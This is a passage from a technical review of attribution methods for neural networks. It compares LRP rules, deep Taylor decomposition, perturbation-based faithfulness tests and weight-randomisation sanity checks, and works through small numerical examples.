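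LRP-γ is designed for units whose contributions have a positive sum, but a logit can be negative. Suppose a logit of −1 comes from contributions of 6 and −7. With γ = 1, the rule doubles the positive contribution, giving 12 and −7, and assigns relevance of −2.4 and 1.4, so the input that raised the logit gets the negative score. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) describes a generalised rule that amplifies the contributions with the same sign as the sum. Here it doubles the −7, giving 6 and −14, and assigns relevance of 0.75 and −1.75, which match the signs of the contributions.

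**The αβ rule** divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, weighting the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, where α − β = 1. (Bach and colleagues add the two terms and require α + β = 1, so their β is negative, while later papers use a positive β.) The rule removes the extreme amplification at a single unit, but it doesn't always give smaller scores than LRP-0. When only one contribution is negative, it receives −β times the relevance, no matter how small the contribution is. In the small network, h₂ receives −5 for lowering logit A by only 1, and the final map is (25, −20).

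*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) lists only LRP-γ and the αβ rule, among these modified rules, as guaranteeing conservation. But even without biases, the αβ formula with α = 2 passes down twice a unit's relevance if the unit has no negative contributions, unless the software handles this case separately.

### What the positive-only rule drops

The positive-only rule is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Sixt and colleagues note that deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation use the same rule, so results published under the three names can be about the same computation.

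For logit A, the positive-only rule gives all of the relevance to h₁ and then all of it to x₁. The resulting map, (5, 0), leaves out both the way x₂ lowers h₁ and every effect that passes through h₂. Yet setting x₂ to 0 would raise logit A from 5 to 8, so x₂ is evidence against the class. Setting x₁ to 0 would lower the logit by 8. LRP-0 gives x₁ a score of 10 and x₂ a score of −5, which overstates both effects but gets their signs right. Both maps add up to 5, so checking for conservation would not detect what the positive-only map leaves out.

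Dropping negative contributions can also assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. Consider ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂), which equals x₁ when neither input is negative. At (1, 1), the two hidden units have the values 2 and 1. LRP-0 gives them relevance of 2 and −1, and the two messages to x₂ cancel, leaving a map of (1, 0). The positive-only rule gives the units relevance of 1 and 0, which produces a map of (½, ½) and assigns half of the relevance to x₂. Sarpong and Commey list this as a general weakness of certain LRP rules.

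The positive-only rule cannot distribute relevance from a logit with no positive contributions, because its numerator and denominator are both zero. This happens for logit A at x = (1, 3), where only h₂ is on. A more serious fault is that, over many layers, the rule's maps come to depend very little on the upper part of the network.

### The bounded-input rule for pixels

Pixels need separate treatment because their values may be negative after preprocessing, and because LRP-0 gives no relevance to a pixel with the value 0. The second problem disappeared when Bach and colleagues rescaled handwritten digits so that white was −1 and black was 1, which let blank areas receive relevance. In their maps, the open top of a "4" counted as evidence for "4" and against "9", since a "9" would have a stroke there.

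The bounded-input rule, which many papers call zᴮ, instead compares each pixel with the lowest value l and the highest value h that it could have:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢw⁺ᵢⱼ − hᵢw⁻ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ (xₘwₘⱼ − lₘw⁺ₘⱼ − hₘw⁻ₘⱼ)] · Rⱼ

The numerator measures how far the pixel is above its minimum if the weight is positive, or below its maximum if the weight is negative. Both quantities are at least zero, so the rule never changes the sign of relevance.

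Suppose both inputs of the small network can range from 0 to 3. For h₁, the numerators are 2·(2 − 0) = 4 for x₁ and (−1)·(1 − 3) = 2 for x₂. If the positive-only rule has given h₁ all 5 units of relevance, the map is (3.33, 1.67). The score for x₂ is now positive because x₂ is 1, and a value of 3 would have made h₁ smaller. Integrated gradients gave x₂ a positive score for a similar reason when the reference input was (1, 3).

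Two simpler rules for the pixel layer do not use the pixel values. The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, and the flat rule divides it equally. Neither rule suits higher layers, because they could assign relevance to inactive units.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Conservation alone doesn't favour any of these rules. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition in 2017 as a way to derive them from a common principle. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and derivatives at one nearby point. If the function is zero at that point, which is then called a root, the products of derivative and distance account for the whole output:

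S(x) ≈ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x̃), where S(x̃) = 0

Each product can serve as a feature's score, but the scores depend on the root. When both hidden units of the small network are on, logit A equals 5x₁ − 5x₂, so every point with x₁ = x₂ is a root. The expansion is exact for each of these roots, but the root (1, 1) gives the map (5, 0), while (2, 2) gives (0, 5). Roots close to (0, 0) give scores close to (10, −5).

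Finding a good root for a deep network is also difficult. Bach and colleagues warn that the nearest root may look identical to the original image, which would make the differences xᵢ − x̃ᵢ uninformative to a viewer. A straight line towards an image of another class crosses a root, but that root probably doesn't look like a real image. Samek and colleagues add that a single expansion relies on gradients that may have shattered.

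Deep Taylor decomposition expands each unit separately, which makes the roots much easier to find. At x = (2, 1), the sum for h₁ is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. Five roots of this sum lead to five different rules.

| Root | Change from (2, 1) | Division of h₁'s value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | both inputs shrink in proportion | 4, −1 | LRP-0 |
| (0.29, 0.57) | both shrink, x₁ by more | 3.43, −0.43 | LRP-γ, γ = 1 |
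| (0.5, 1) | only x₁ shrinks | 3, 0 | positive-only |
| (1, 2) | x₁ moves towards 0, x₂ towards 3 | 2, 1 | bounded-input |
| (0.8, 1.6) | shortest distance to a root | 2.4, 0.6 | w² |

According to Sixt and colleagues, the choice among these rules in deep Taylor decomposition depends on the values that the inputs can take. The positive-only rule is used after a ReLU, where no value can be negative, the bounded-input rule for pixels with known limits, and the w² rule for inputs without limits. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that the derivation covers the αβ rule only when α = 1 and β = 0, so it does not support the setting α = 2 and β = 1. In their overview of the method, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) present deep Taylor decomposition as LRP's theoretical justification.

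The derivation is weakest where it moves from a unit's value to its relevance. The expansion is supposed to divide the relevance of h₁, which the usual derivation treats as the value of h₁ times a constant. Under the positive-only rule, the relevance of h₁ is the whole of logit A, so the constant would be 5/3. But logit A also depends on h₂, which changes with the same inputs. At (0.5, 1), h₁ is 0, so the point is a root of the unit, but h₂ is 2.5 and logit A is −2.5, so it is not a root of the relevance.

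Sixt and Landgraf (2022) generalized this kind of objection in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The framework reduces to gradient × input if the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, but it can justify any map if the roots can move with the input. The expansion also requires the roots to lie in the same linear region as the input, and they found that the roots used in practice did not.

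Samek and colleagues would reply that gradient × input uses a worse root, because a point near the origin is far from the actual input and causes spurious negative scores. But in the small network, the negative score of x₂ reflects a real effect, since removing x₂ raises logit A. Deep Taylor decomposition is best seen as a way to generate and compare rules. It doesn't show that the positive-only rule is more faithful than gradient × input. That has to be tested on actual networks.

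### Composites

In practice, people usually use a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. Even in the small network, the map depends on which rule is used at which layer. With LRP-0 at the logit and the positive-only rule at the hidden units, the map for A is (6, −1). Swapping the two rules gives (6.67, −1.67). Keeping LRP-0 at the logit and using the bounded-input rule at the hidden units, with limits of 0 and 3, gives (3.75, 1.25), so x₂ becomes evidence for the class instead of against it.

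Bermúdez Schettino describes two composites for image classifiers, with layers numbered from the pixels upwards. The first uses the bounded-input rule for the pixels, LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 for layers 1–16, LRP-ε with ε = 0.25 for layers 17–30, and LRP-0 for the remaining layers. The second also uses the bounded-input rule for the pixels, then LRP-γ with γ decreasing in steps from 0.5 near the pixels to 0 near the output.

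Both composites stay close to LRP-0 near the output and favour positive contributions more strongly near the pixels. This makes sense because negative contributions in the top layers help to distinguish one class from another, whereas by the lower layers LRP-0 may have amplified many near-cancellations, so there is more to gain from a rule that suppresses them. Sarpong and Commey, however, say that LRP-γ is for the upper layers of deep classifiers. The conflict may be partly about terminology, as Bermúdez Schettino calls the pixel layer the "upper" layer and the layers next to the output the "lower" ones.

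Other composites match rules to types of layer. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses LRP-ε in the top layer of its tissue-image classifiers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. The top layer is fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from all the units below. The EpsilonPlusFlat composite in Zennit, a software library for LRP, uses LRP-ε for fully connected layers, the positive-only rule for convolutional layers and the flat rule for the first layer.

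Software may also rewrite the network before it applies any rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tries merging each batch-normalisation layer with the neighbouring layer. The merged network produces the same logits but has different weights and biases, so the rules can produce a different map. Bermúdez Schettino found no formal definition of the form a network should have before LRP is applied.

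According to Bermúdez Schettino, most of the early support for particular rules came from looking at heatmaps. This favors rules whose maps look plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes the need to adjust the settings for each dataset as the main problem with the modified rules. *EVO-LRP* automates this with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the settings and keeps those that score best. Because the search selects settings for their score on a particular measure, a high score on that measure is weak evidence for the method, and an independent test is needed.

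Many studies nevertheless label their results only "LRP". For example, the main text of *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* says that LRP propagates the output backward through the model and leaves the details to an appendix. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) uses a more informative design, applying LRP-ε, LRP-γ, the positive-only rule and the αβ rule to one fixed model and the same test graphs. Any difference between the maps must therefore come from the rules.

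A faithfulness score for LRP-0 is effectively a score for gradient × input, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about a composite built mainly from the positive-only rule. To interpret a result for "LRP", they need to know the rule in each layer, the values of ε, γ or α, and how the software treated biases and batch normalisation.

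## Perturbation tests: does removing the highlighted input change the output?

Gradient methods and LRP rules can give many different maps for the same logit. Perturbation tests compare these maps by removing the features that each one ranks highest. They need no labels or human judges, so they satisfy Jacovi and Goldberg's rules. Dembinsky and colleagues add that automatic tests save time and money. But the results depend on what replaces the removed features, and different versions of the test often rank the same maps differently.

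### Pixel flipping

Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels of handwritten digits between black and white, starting with the most relevant. In *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017) extended this test to photographs. They did the following for each image and each method.

1. They computed a map for the class that the network predicted, and ranked squares of 9 × 9 pixels by their scores.
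2. They replaced the top square with random values and recorded the new class score.
3. They replaced the next square as well, and continued down the ranking.

The result is a curve that shows how the class score changes as more of the image disappears. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and x⁽⁰⁾ is the original, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop over L steps:

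AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [S(x) − S(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0, …, L

A larger area means that the score fell sooner, which counts in the map's favour. The test can also remove the least relevant squares first, and the score should then stay high for as long as possible if the map is good.

Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced 100 squares in each image, about 16% of its area, for 5,040 images from each of three collections. They concluded that LRP explained the networks' decisions better than DeconvNet or the plain gradient. This result helped to establish LRP, but the tests used convolutional networks of the time and LRP settings that predate LRP-γ. The gradient maps were also unsigned, so they could not distinguish pixels that raised the score from pixels that lowered it.

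Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two similar measures in *RISE*. The deletion score is the area under the curve as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score is the area under the curve as the highest-ranked pixels are restored to a blurred copy of the image, so higher is better. If deletion also replaced pixels with those from the blurred copy, insertion would be the same as deleting the least relevant pixels first, in reverse.

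### The test on the small network

In the small network at x = (2, 1), setting x₁ to 0 lowers logit A by 8, while setting x₂ to 0 raises it by 3. Setting both to 0 gives a logit of 0 in either order, so the AOPC depends only on which feature a map ranks first.

| Order of removal | Logit A at each step | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 5, −3, 0 | (0 + 8 + 5)/3 = 4.33 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 5, 8, 0 | (0 − 3 + 5)/3 = 0.67 |

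Gradient × input gives (10, −5) and the positive-only rule gives (5, 0). Both maps rank x₁ first, so both get an AOPC of 4.33. Only gradient × input shows that x₂ counts against the class, but a test that uses only the ranking cannot detect this difference. The absolute gradient is (5, 5), which ties the two features, so its AOPC is 4.33 or 0.67 depending on how the software breaks the tie.

Other tests compare the scores themselves with the measured changes in output. The measured drops are 8 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. Gradient × input is off by 2 for each feature and the positive-only map is off by 3 for each, so their mean squared errors are 4 and 9. This test does penalise the positive-only map for leaving out the negative evidence, but only slightly.

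The two features correctly tie in absolute gradient, because the logit is equally sensitive to both. Removing a feature tests something closer to its contribution, so a plain gradient that does badly on a removal test may still correctly describe the model's sensitivity.

The result also depends on the replacement value. If the test replaces features with the values in (1, 3) instead of zeros, changing x₁ to 1 lowers logit A by 5 and changing x₂ to 3 lowers it by 10, so a map must rank x₂ first to pass. Integrated gradients with (1, 3) as its reference input gives (4, 9) and passes, while gradient × input fails. A test that replaces pixels with black therefore tends to favour methods whose reference input is black.

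### Altered inputs and the training data

The main objection to perturbation tests is that a photograph covered in squares of noise is unlike anything the network was trained on, so the class score may fall because of the noise itself rather than the lost information. The score can also rise even though evidence for the class has been covered. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) put a black rectangle over part of the farmland in a satellite image, and the classifier's confidence that the image contained agricultural land rose from 0.90 to 0.99.

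Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) responded with ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. For each attribution method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, in steps from 10% to 90% of the pixels. They then trained new networks on the altered images and measured the networks' accuracy. Since the new networks had seen these replacement pixels throughout training, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information.

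In ROAR, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did not beat random removal either, but two of its variants clearly did. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other takes their variance. ROAR did not include LRP.

The random rankings also showed how redundant the pixels in photographs are. On ImageNet, a network trained with 90% of pixels removed at random still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on intact images.

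This redundancy makes ROAR hard to interpret as a test of faithfulness. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data and the model uses only the first. A faithful map assigns all the relevance to the first. But once that feature is removed from every image, a new model can learn from the second and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map scores poorly on ROAR. A map that splits the relevance between the two features would score well, even though the original model ignores one of them. ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed pixels carry that the remaining pixels lack, which depends on the dataset and the new model, while faithfulness concerns the original model.

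In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a method always selects the outline of the bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole that a retrained network can learn to recognise. A good map can then look bad because the network can still identify the class from the hole.

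Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), keeps the original network, so it tests the model that the map is supposed to explain. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the removal harder to detect. Rong, Leemann and colleagues report that this made the rankings from different removal orders more consistent and used up to 99% less computation than retraining. ROAD reduces the mismatch with the training data but doesn't eliminate it, since a photograph with a large smoothed area is still unusual.

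### How the baselines fare in recent comparisons

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 attribution methods on image classifiers using ten perturbation metrics. The paper's own method, also called DeepFaith, is a separate network that learns to produce attribution maps. It came first or tied for first on all 12 tasks, which covered image, text and tabular data.

This is weak evidence for DeepFaith, because its training optimised for the metrics in the comparison. Part of its training objective rewards a high correlation between the total score of a set of features and the change in output when those features are removed, and four of the ten metrics have the same form. DeepFaith also learns from the maps of existing methods, and Guo and colleagues kept only the maps that passed a threshold on all ten metrics.

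The ranks of the existing methods are more informative. The table gives their average rank over the ten metrics, from 1 (best) to 15 (worst). ResNet-50 and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, and DeiT is an image transformer. The retina columns are for eye scans.

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, EfficientNet | ImageNet, DeiT | Retina, ResNet-50 | Retina, EfficientNet | Retina, DeiT |
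|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| LRP | 4.5 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.0 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 10.4 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 12.3 |
| Plain gradient | 10.6 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| Gradient × input | 10.7 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 5.7 |

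On the convolutional networks, LRP was the best of the existing methods in three of four tasks, while the plain gradient and gradient × input were near the bottom. This agrees with the 2017 result. LRP-0 would be close to gradient × input on ResNet-50, so LRP's good results there probably come from the other rules. Guo and colleagues list ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.25, but not which layers use which rule.

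The order is reversed on DeiT, where gradient × input did well and LRP did badly, perhaps because LRP's standard rules were not designed for attention layers. One of the two DeiT results is hard to check because the detailed scores Guo and colleagues print for DeiT on ImageNet are the same as those for EfficientNet on the retina scans.

The plain gradient did less badly outside images. Among nine methods, its average rank was between 4.7 and 5.9 on four text classifiers, and it tied for second on a small network that predicts age groups from health data.

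Four of the ten averaged metrics remove the highest-ranked features first and differ mainly in how they group the features or compute the area, so the average counts nearly the same test four times. The comparison also disadvantaged LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimate scores by rerunning the model on many altered copies of the input. Guo and colleagues allowed them only ten samples per image, although each image has 196 patches to score, so beating those two methods in this comparison means little.

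Klotz and colleagues found a smaller advantage for LRP. They trained ResNets on three collections of satellite images and compared five methods with random maps. Their LRP composite used LRP-γ in the first third of the network, LRP-ε in the middle and LRP-0 in the last third. They did not test the plain gradient.

Klotz and colleagues used two faithfulness metrics. Faithfulness Estimate is the correlation between the relevance scores of the removed pixels and the drop in the model's certainty. IROF (iterative removal of features) removes whole segments of the image, highest-ranked first, and measures how quickly the certainty falls. Higher is better for both. The formula they print for IROF gives the area under the curve, for which lower would be better, but their scores fit the usual definition, the area over the curve. Each cell gives the scores for BigEarthNet, DeepGlobe and Five Billion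 Pixels, in that order.

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | IROF |
|---|---|---|
| LRP composite | 0.61, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.51, 0.66, 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.73, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.56, 0.65, 0.62 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.66, 0.67, 0.75 | 0.59, 0.65, 0.59 |
| Occlusion | 0.64, 0.75, 0.81 | 0.48, 0.68, 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.61, 0.53, 0.65 | 0.54, 0.66, 0.55 |
| Random map | 0.39, 0.44, 0.37 | 0.44, 0.57, 0.39 |

LRP beat the random maps every time but never ranked first. The real methods often differ less from each other than from the random maps, especially on IROF. Occlusion had the highest average Faithfulness Estimate, but it has an advantage on that test because it computes its scores by covering parts of the image and rerunning the model, which is much like what the test does.

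Klotz and colleagues also tested the metrics themselves by adding noise to the images or to the model's weights. A reliable metric should give similar scores when the noise is too weak to change the prediction, and worse scores when it is strong enough to change it. On a combined scale where 1 is perfect, Faithfulness Estimate scored 0.56 and IROF 0.60. The best of the ten metrics, which measures how stable a map is under small changes to the input, scored 0.79.

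They explain the low reliability partly by the redundancy of satellite images. A forest or a field can fill most of the image, and any part of it is enough to identify it. In one example, the model's certainty that an image showed agricultural land was still 0.64 after removing half the pixels, most relevant first, and 0.31 after removing 90%. A slow decline like this may reflect the image's redundancy more than the map's faithfulness.

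Changing the procedure made IROF more reliable. On BigEarthNet, its reliability was 0.58 with random replacement values, 0.61 with black and 0.64 with the mean value. Using the mean value and removing the least relevant segments first raised it to 0.75. Klotz and colleagues recommend this version, but they note that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. A metric can give consistent scores and still measure something other than faithfulness.

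### Why the tests disagree

Guo and colleagues' scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how much a method's rank can differ between deletion and insertion. Integrated gradients ranked first of the 15 methods on deletion (0.078) but eleventh on insertion (0.368). Guided backpropagation ranked fourteenth on deletion (0.250) and fourth on insertion (0.513). LRP ranked fourth on deletion and sixth on insertion, so its good average comes from doing fairly well on both. Reporting only one of these scores could make either integrated gradients or guided backpropagation look like the better method.

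Unreliable measurement may cause some of this disagreement, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that tests can disagree even when the measurements are exact. They build a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then evaluate three maps with three tests.

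| Map | Infidelity: squared error in predicting the four single drops (lower is better) | Sufficiency: drop when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness: drop when the top two features are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map does best on one test, and the results conflict because the features interact. Features 3 and 4 can stand in for each other, so removing only one of them lowers the output by just 2 or 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature alone, but not the effect of removing these two together. Better replacement values or more samples would not make the three tests agree.

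The example also limits a theoretical claim in *DeepFaith*. Guo and colleagues prove that a single map can be the best on all ten of their metrics, but the proof requires scores whose sums put every set of features in the right order. No such scores exist for this model. To match the results of removing one feature at a time, feature 1 must score higher than feature 3, and feature 2 higher than feature 4. Features 1 and 2 must then have a higher total than features 3 and 4, although removing 3 and 4 together does more damage.

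Shanklin and colleagues describe each test by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They analyse eight tests in this way and sort them by what they take a map to claim. Infidelity and similar tests treat the scores as predictions of how the output will change. AOPC and comprehensiveness assume that the model depends on the top features. Sufficiency and insertion assume that the top features are enough to support the output. (ROAR is outside the scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.)

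A map alone doesn't show which of these claims is intended, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should depend on what the map is for. Their main example is a letter explaining why a lender refused someone credit. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter. If the lender's record of the credit history or credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

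Removing one input at a time can also miss factors that matter. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both, removing just one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter.

This argument explains much of the disagreement, but not every choice in a perturbation test depends on the test's purpose. A black rectangle that raises a classifier's confidence in the label "farmland" is hard to defend as a deliberate choice of comparison. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the replacement value is part of the question or part of the measurement. Their solution also requires a definite use for the map, which comparisons on ImageNet usually lack. In these cases, reporting removal and retention tests separately is more informative than reporting an average rank, because a method like guided backpropagation can do well on one and badly on the other.

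## Randomisation tests: does the map change when the weights are destroyed?

Unlike perturbation tests, which alter the input, randomisation tests keep the input fixed and alter the model. If replacing the trained weights with random numbers barely changes a method's map, the map can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues developed a set of tests based on this idea in 2018 and applied them to the popular methods of the time.

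A randomisation test can show that a method is bad but not that it is good, which is why Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and output the result as a map would always pass, because new weights would give a new map, but its maps would explain nothing.

### Three ways to remove what a network has learned

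In cascading randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues gave the top layer new random weights and recomputed the map. They then randomised the next layer down, and continued until no trained weights remained. In independent randomisation, they randomised a single layer and kept the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

They ran these tests on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. The smaller networks classified either handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). Randomising Inception v3 took 17 steps, one for each block of layers, and each step also reset the biases and batch normalisation. The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results.

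The third test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained new networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. If a saliency method produces similar maps for these networks and a normally trained one, it is not showing how the images relate to their labels.

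Similar maps are weaker evidence against a method in this test than when the weights are random. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper pointed out that a network might use the same features to memorise an image as to classify it, so a faithful method could give similar maps for both networks. The reviewer still expected some difference between the maps.

### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures.

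- **Spearman correlation with signs** ranks the features by score in each map and correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- **Spearman correlation of absolute values** does the same after dropping the signs, so a score of −10 ranks above a score of 5.
- **SSIM** compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of the two maps in small windows, here 5 pixels wide, and averages the results.
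- **HOG similarity** (from "histogram of oriented gradients") divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes in each cell, and correlates the two records. It is sensitive to outlines.

They used SSIM and HOG similarity only for ImageNet, because both measures suit natural images better than digits or clothing.

To find out what a low score looks like, they compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures came out within 0.005 of zero, so a high score isn't automatic. But noise is an undemanding comparison because it has no trace of the photograph. Two maps of the same photograph can be similar just because they share its structure, and the noise comparison doesn't show how much similarity to expect from that alone.

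The small network shows why the signs matter. At x = (2, 1), gradient × input gives (10, −5) for logit A, whose output weights are 2 and −1. Suppose randomisation happens to change these weights to −2 and 1. The logit becomes −5 and the map becomes (−10, 5). Evidence for the class is now evidence against it, and the signed Spearman correlation between the two maps is −1. If we take absolute values, both maps are (10, 5) and the correlation is 1. The plain gradient goes from (5, −5) to (−5, 5), so its absolute values don't change either.

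### What happened to each method

On Inception v3, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed drastically once the top layer had random weights and stayed different as the randomisation moved down. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, though a programming error affected part of this result. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) reports in its summary of the findings that both guided methods also failed the test with shuffled labels.

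Gradient × input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In the main example, a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still recognisable after the weights in several blocks were randomised, so SSIM and the correlation of absolute values stayed fairly high. But the signed correlation fell sharply, because the positive and negative scores inside the outline no longer matched those in the original map.

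The paper's main text covers LRP only by noting that LRP-ε approximates gradient × input on a ReLU network, and an appendix adds a cascading test of LRP-ε on MNIST. The paper does not cover the positive-only rule, the αβ rule or composites. Its results therefore apply to LRP-0, and to LRP-ε if ε is small, but they do not show whether LRP in general passes or fails. Sixt and colleagues tested the other rules two years later and found that the positive-only rule fails badly, because repeated multiplication by non-negative matrices erases the influence of the upper layers.

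SmoothGrad maps can be slow to change as the weights are randomised. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the cascading test to a crop-disease classifier, using 40 images of apple leaves. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation with the original map.

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| and the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| and blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
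| and blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| and blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. The table supports the first conclusion, since a map that still correlates at 0.75 with the original after the classifier's weights are randomised reveals little about how the classifier tells diseases apart. The second conclusion is too strong, because if image structure alone determined the map, the correlation would have stayed high throughout, but it fell to 0.32 when the randomisation reached blocks 14–17. SmoothGrad's map depended on the trained weights in the middle of the network and much less on those at the top.

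Grad-CAM keeps a correlation of 0.39 after the first step because randomising the classifier scrambles the weights that Grad-CAM gives to the feature maps but leaves the feature maps themselves as trained. Places where many feature maps are active tend to score high under either set of weights.

### Why the outline survives multiplication by the input

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) attributes the poor performance of integrated gradients, gradient × input and DeepLIFT on images to a factor that doesn't depend on the weights. All three methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from a reference input, and this factor is the same for a trained network and a random one.

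Adebayo and colleagues isolated the effect by leaving out the network. They multiplied one input by two unrelated random vectors, standing in for the gradients of two models, and compared the products. With an MNIST digit, both products still show the digit, because the black background is stored as 0 and stays 0 when multiplied. They concluded that the input's structure dominates the product.

They also worked through the linear model y = w·x. The plain gradient is w, so random weights give a map of pure noise and the method passes. Integrated gradients with a black reference input gives wᵢxᵢ, which for random weights is a noisy copy of the image. (The paper prints half this value, evidently a slip, since the scores would then add up to only half the output.)

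The same reviewer who questioned the label test thought the MNIST demonstration was a side effect of a deeper problem, which is that methods that multiply by the input give zero a special role. This makes some sense for digits, where zero means no stroke, but in a photograph there is no reason to treat black differently from grey or white. The reviewer also expected random gradients to change the ranking much more on ImageNet, where few pixels are exactly zero.

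The outline is correct if the map is meant to measure contribution, since a black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline. But a bird's outline in such a map does not show that the network has learned to recognise birds. Comparing the map with the input, as well as with a random model's map, helps guard against this mistake. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for a weather-forecasting network similar to GraphCast. It correlates the trained model's integrated-gradients maps with those of five randomised copies, and correlates both kinds of map with the input. If the trained model's map resembles the random model's map only as much as both resemble the input, the input accounts for the similarity.

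### The comparison with edge detectors

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so that step can't explain the outlines in its maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the output of an edge detector, and also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps of this altered image looked much like those of the original.

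They explain the edges with a simple network that slides one filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area, neighbouring units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, some units are active and others are inactive, so the gradient changes.

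A row of six pixels with values 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 is enough to show this. Each unit computes ReLU(2 × left pixel − 3 × right pixel) for a pair of neighbours. The sum is −4 for two 4s and −1 for two 1s, so those units are off. Only the unit at the edge is on, with a sum of 8 − 3 = 5. The gradient for the six pixels is therefore (0, 0, 2, −3, 0, 0), which marks the edge exactly, although the weights 2 and −3 were chosen arbitrarily, not trained.

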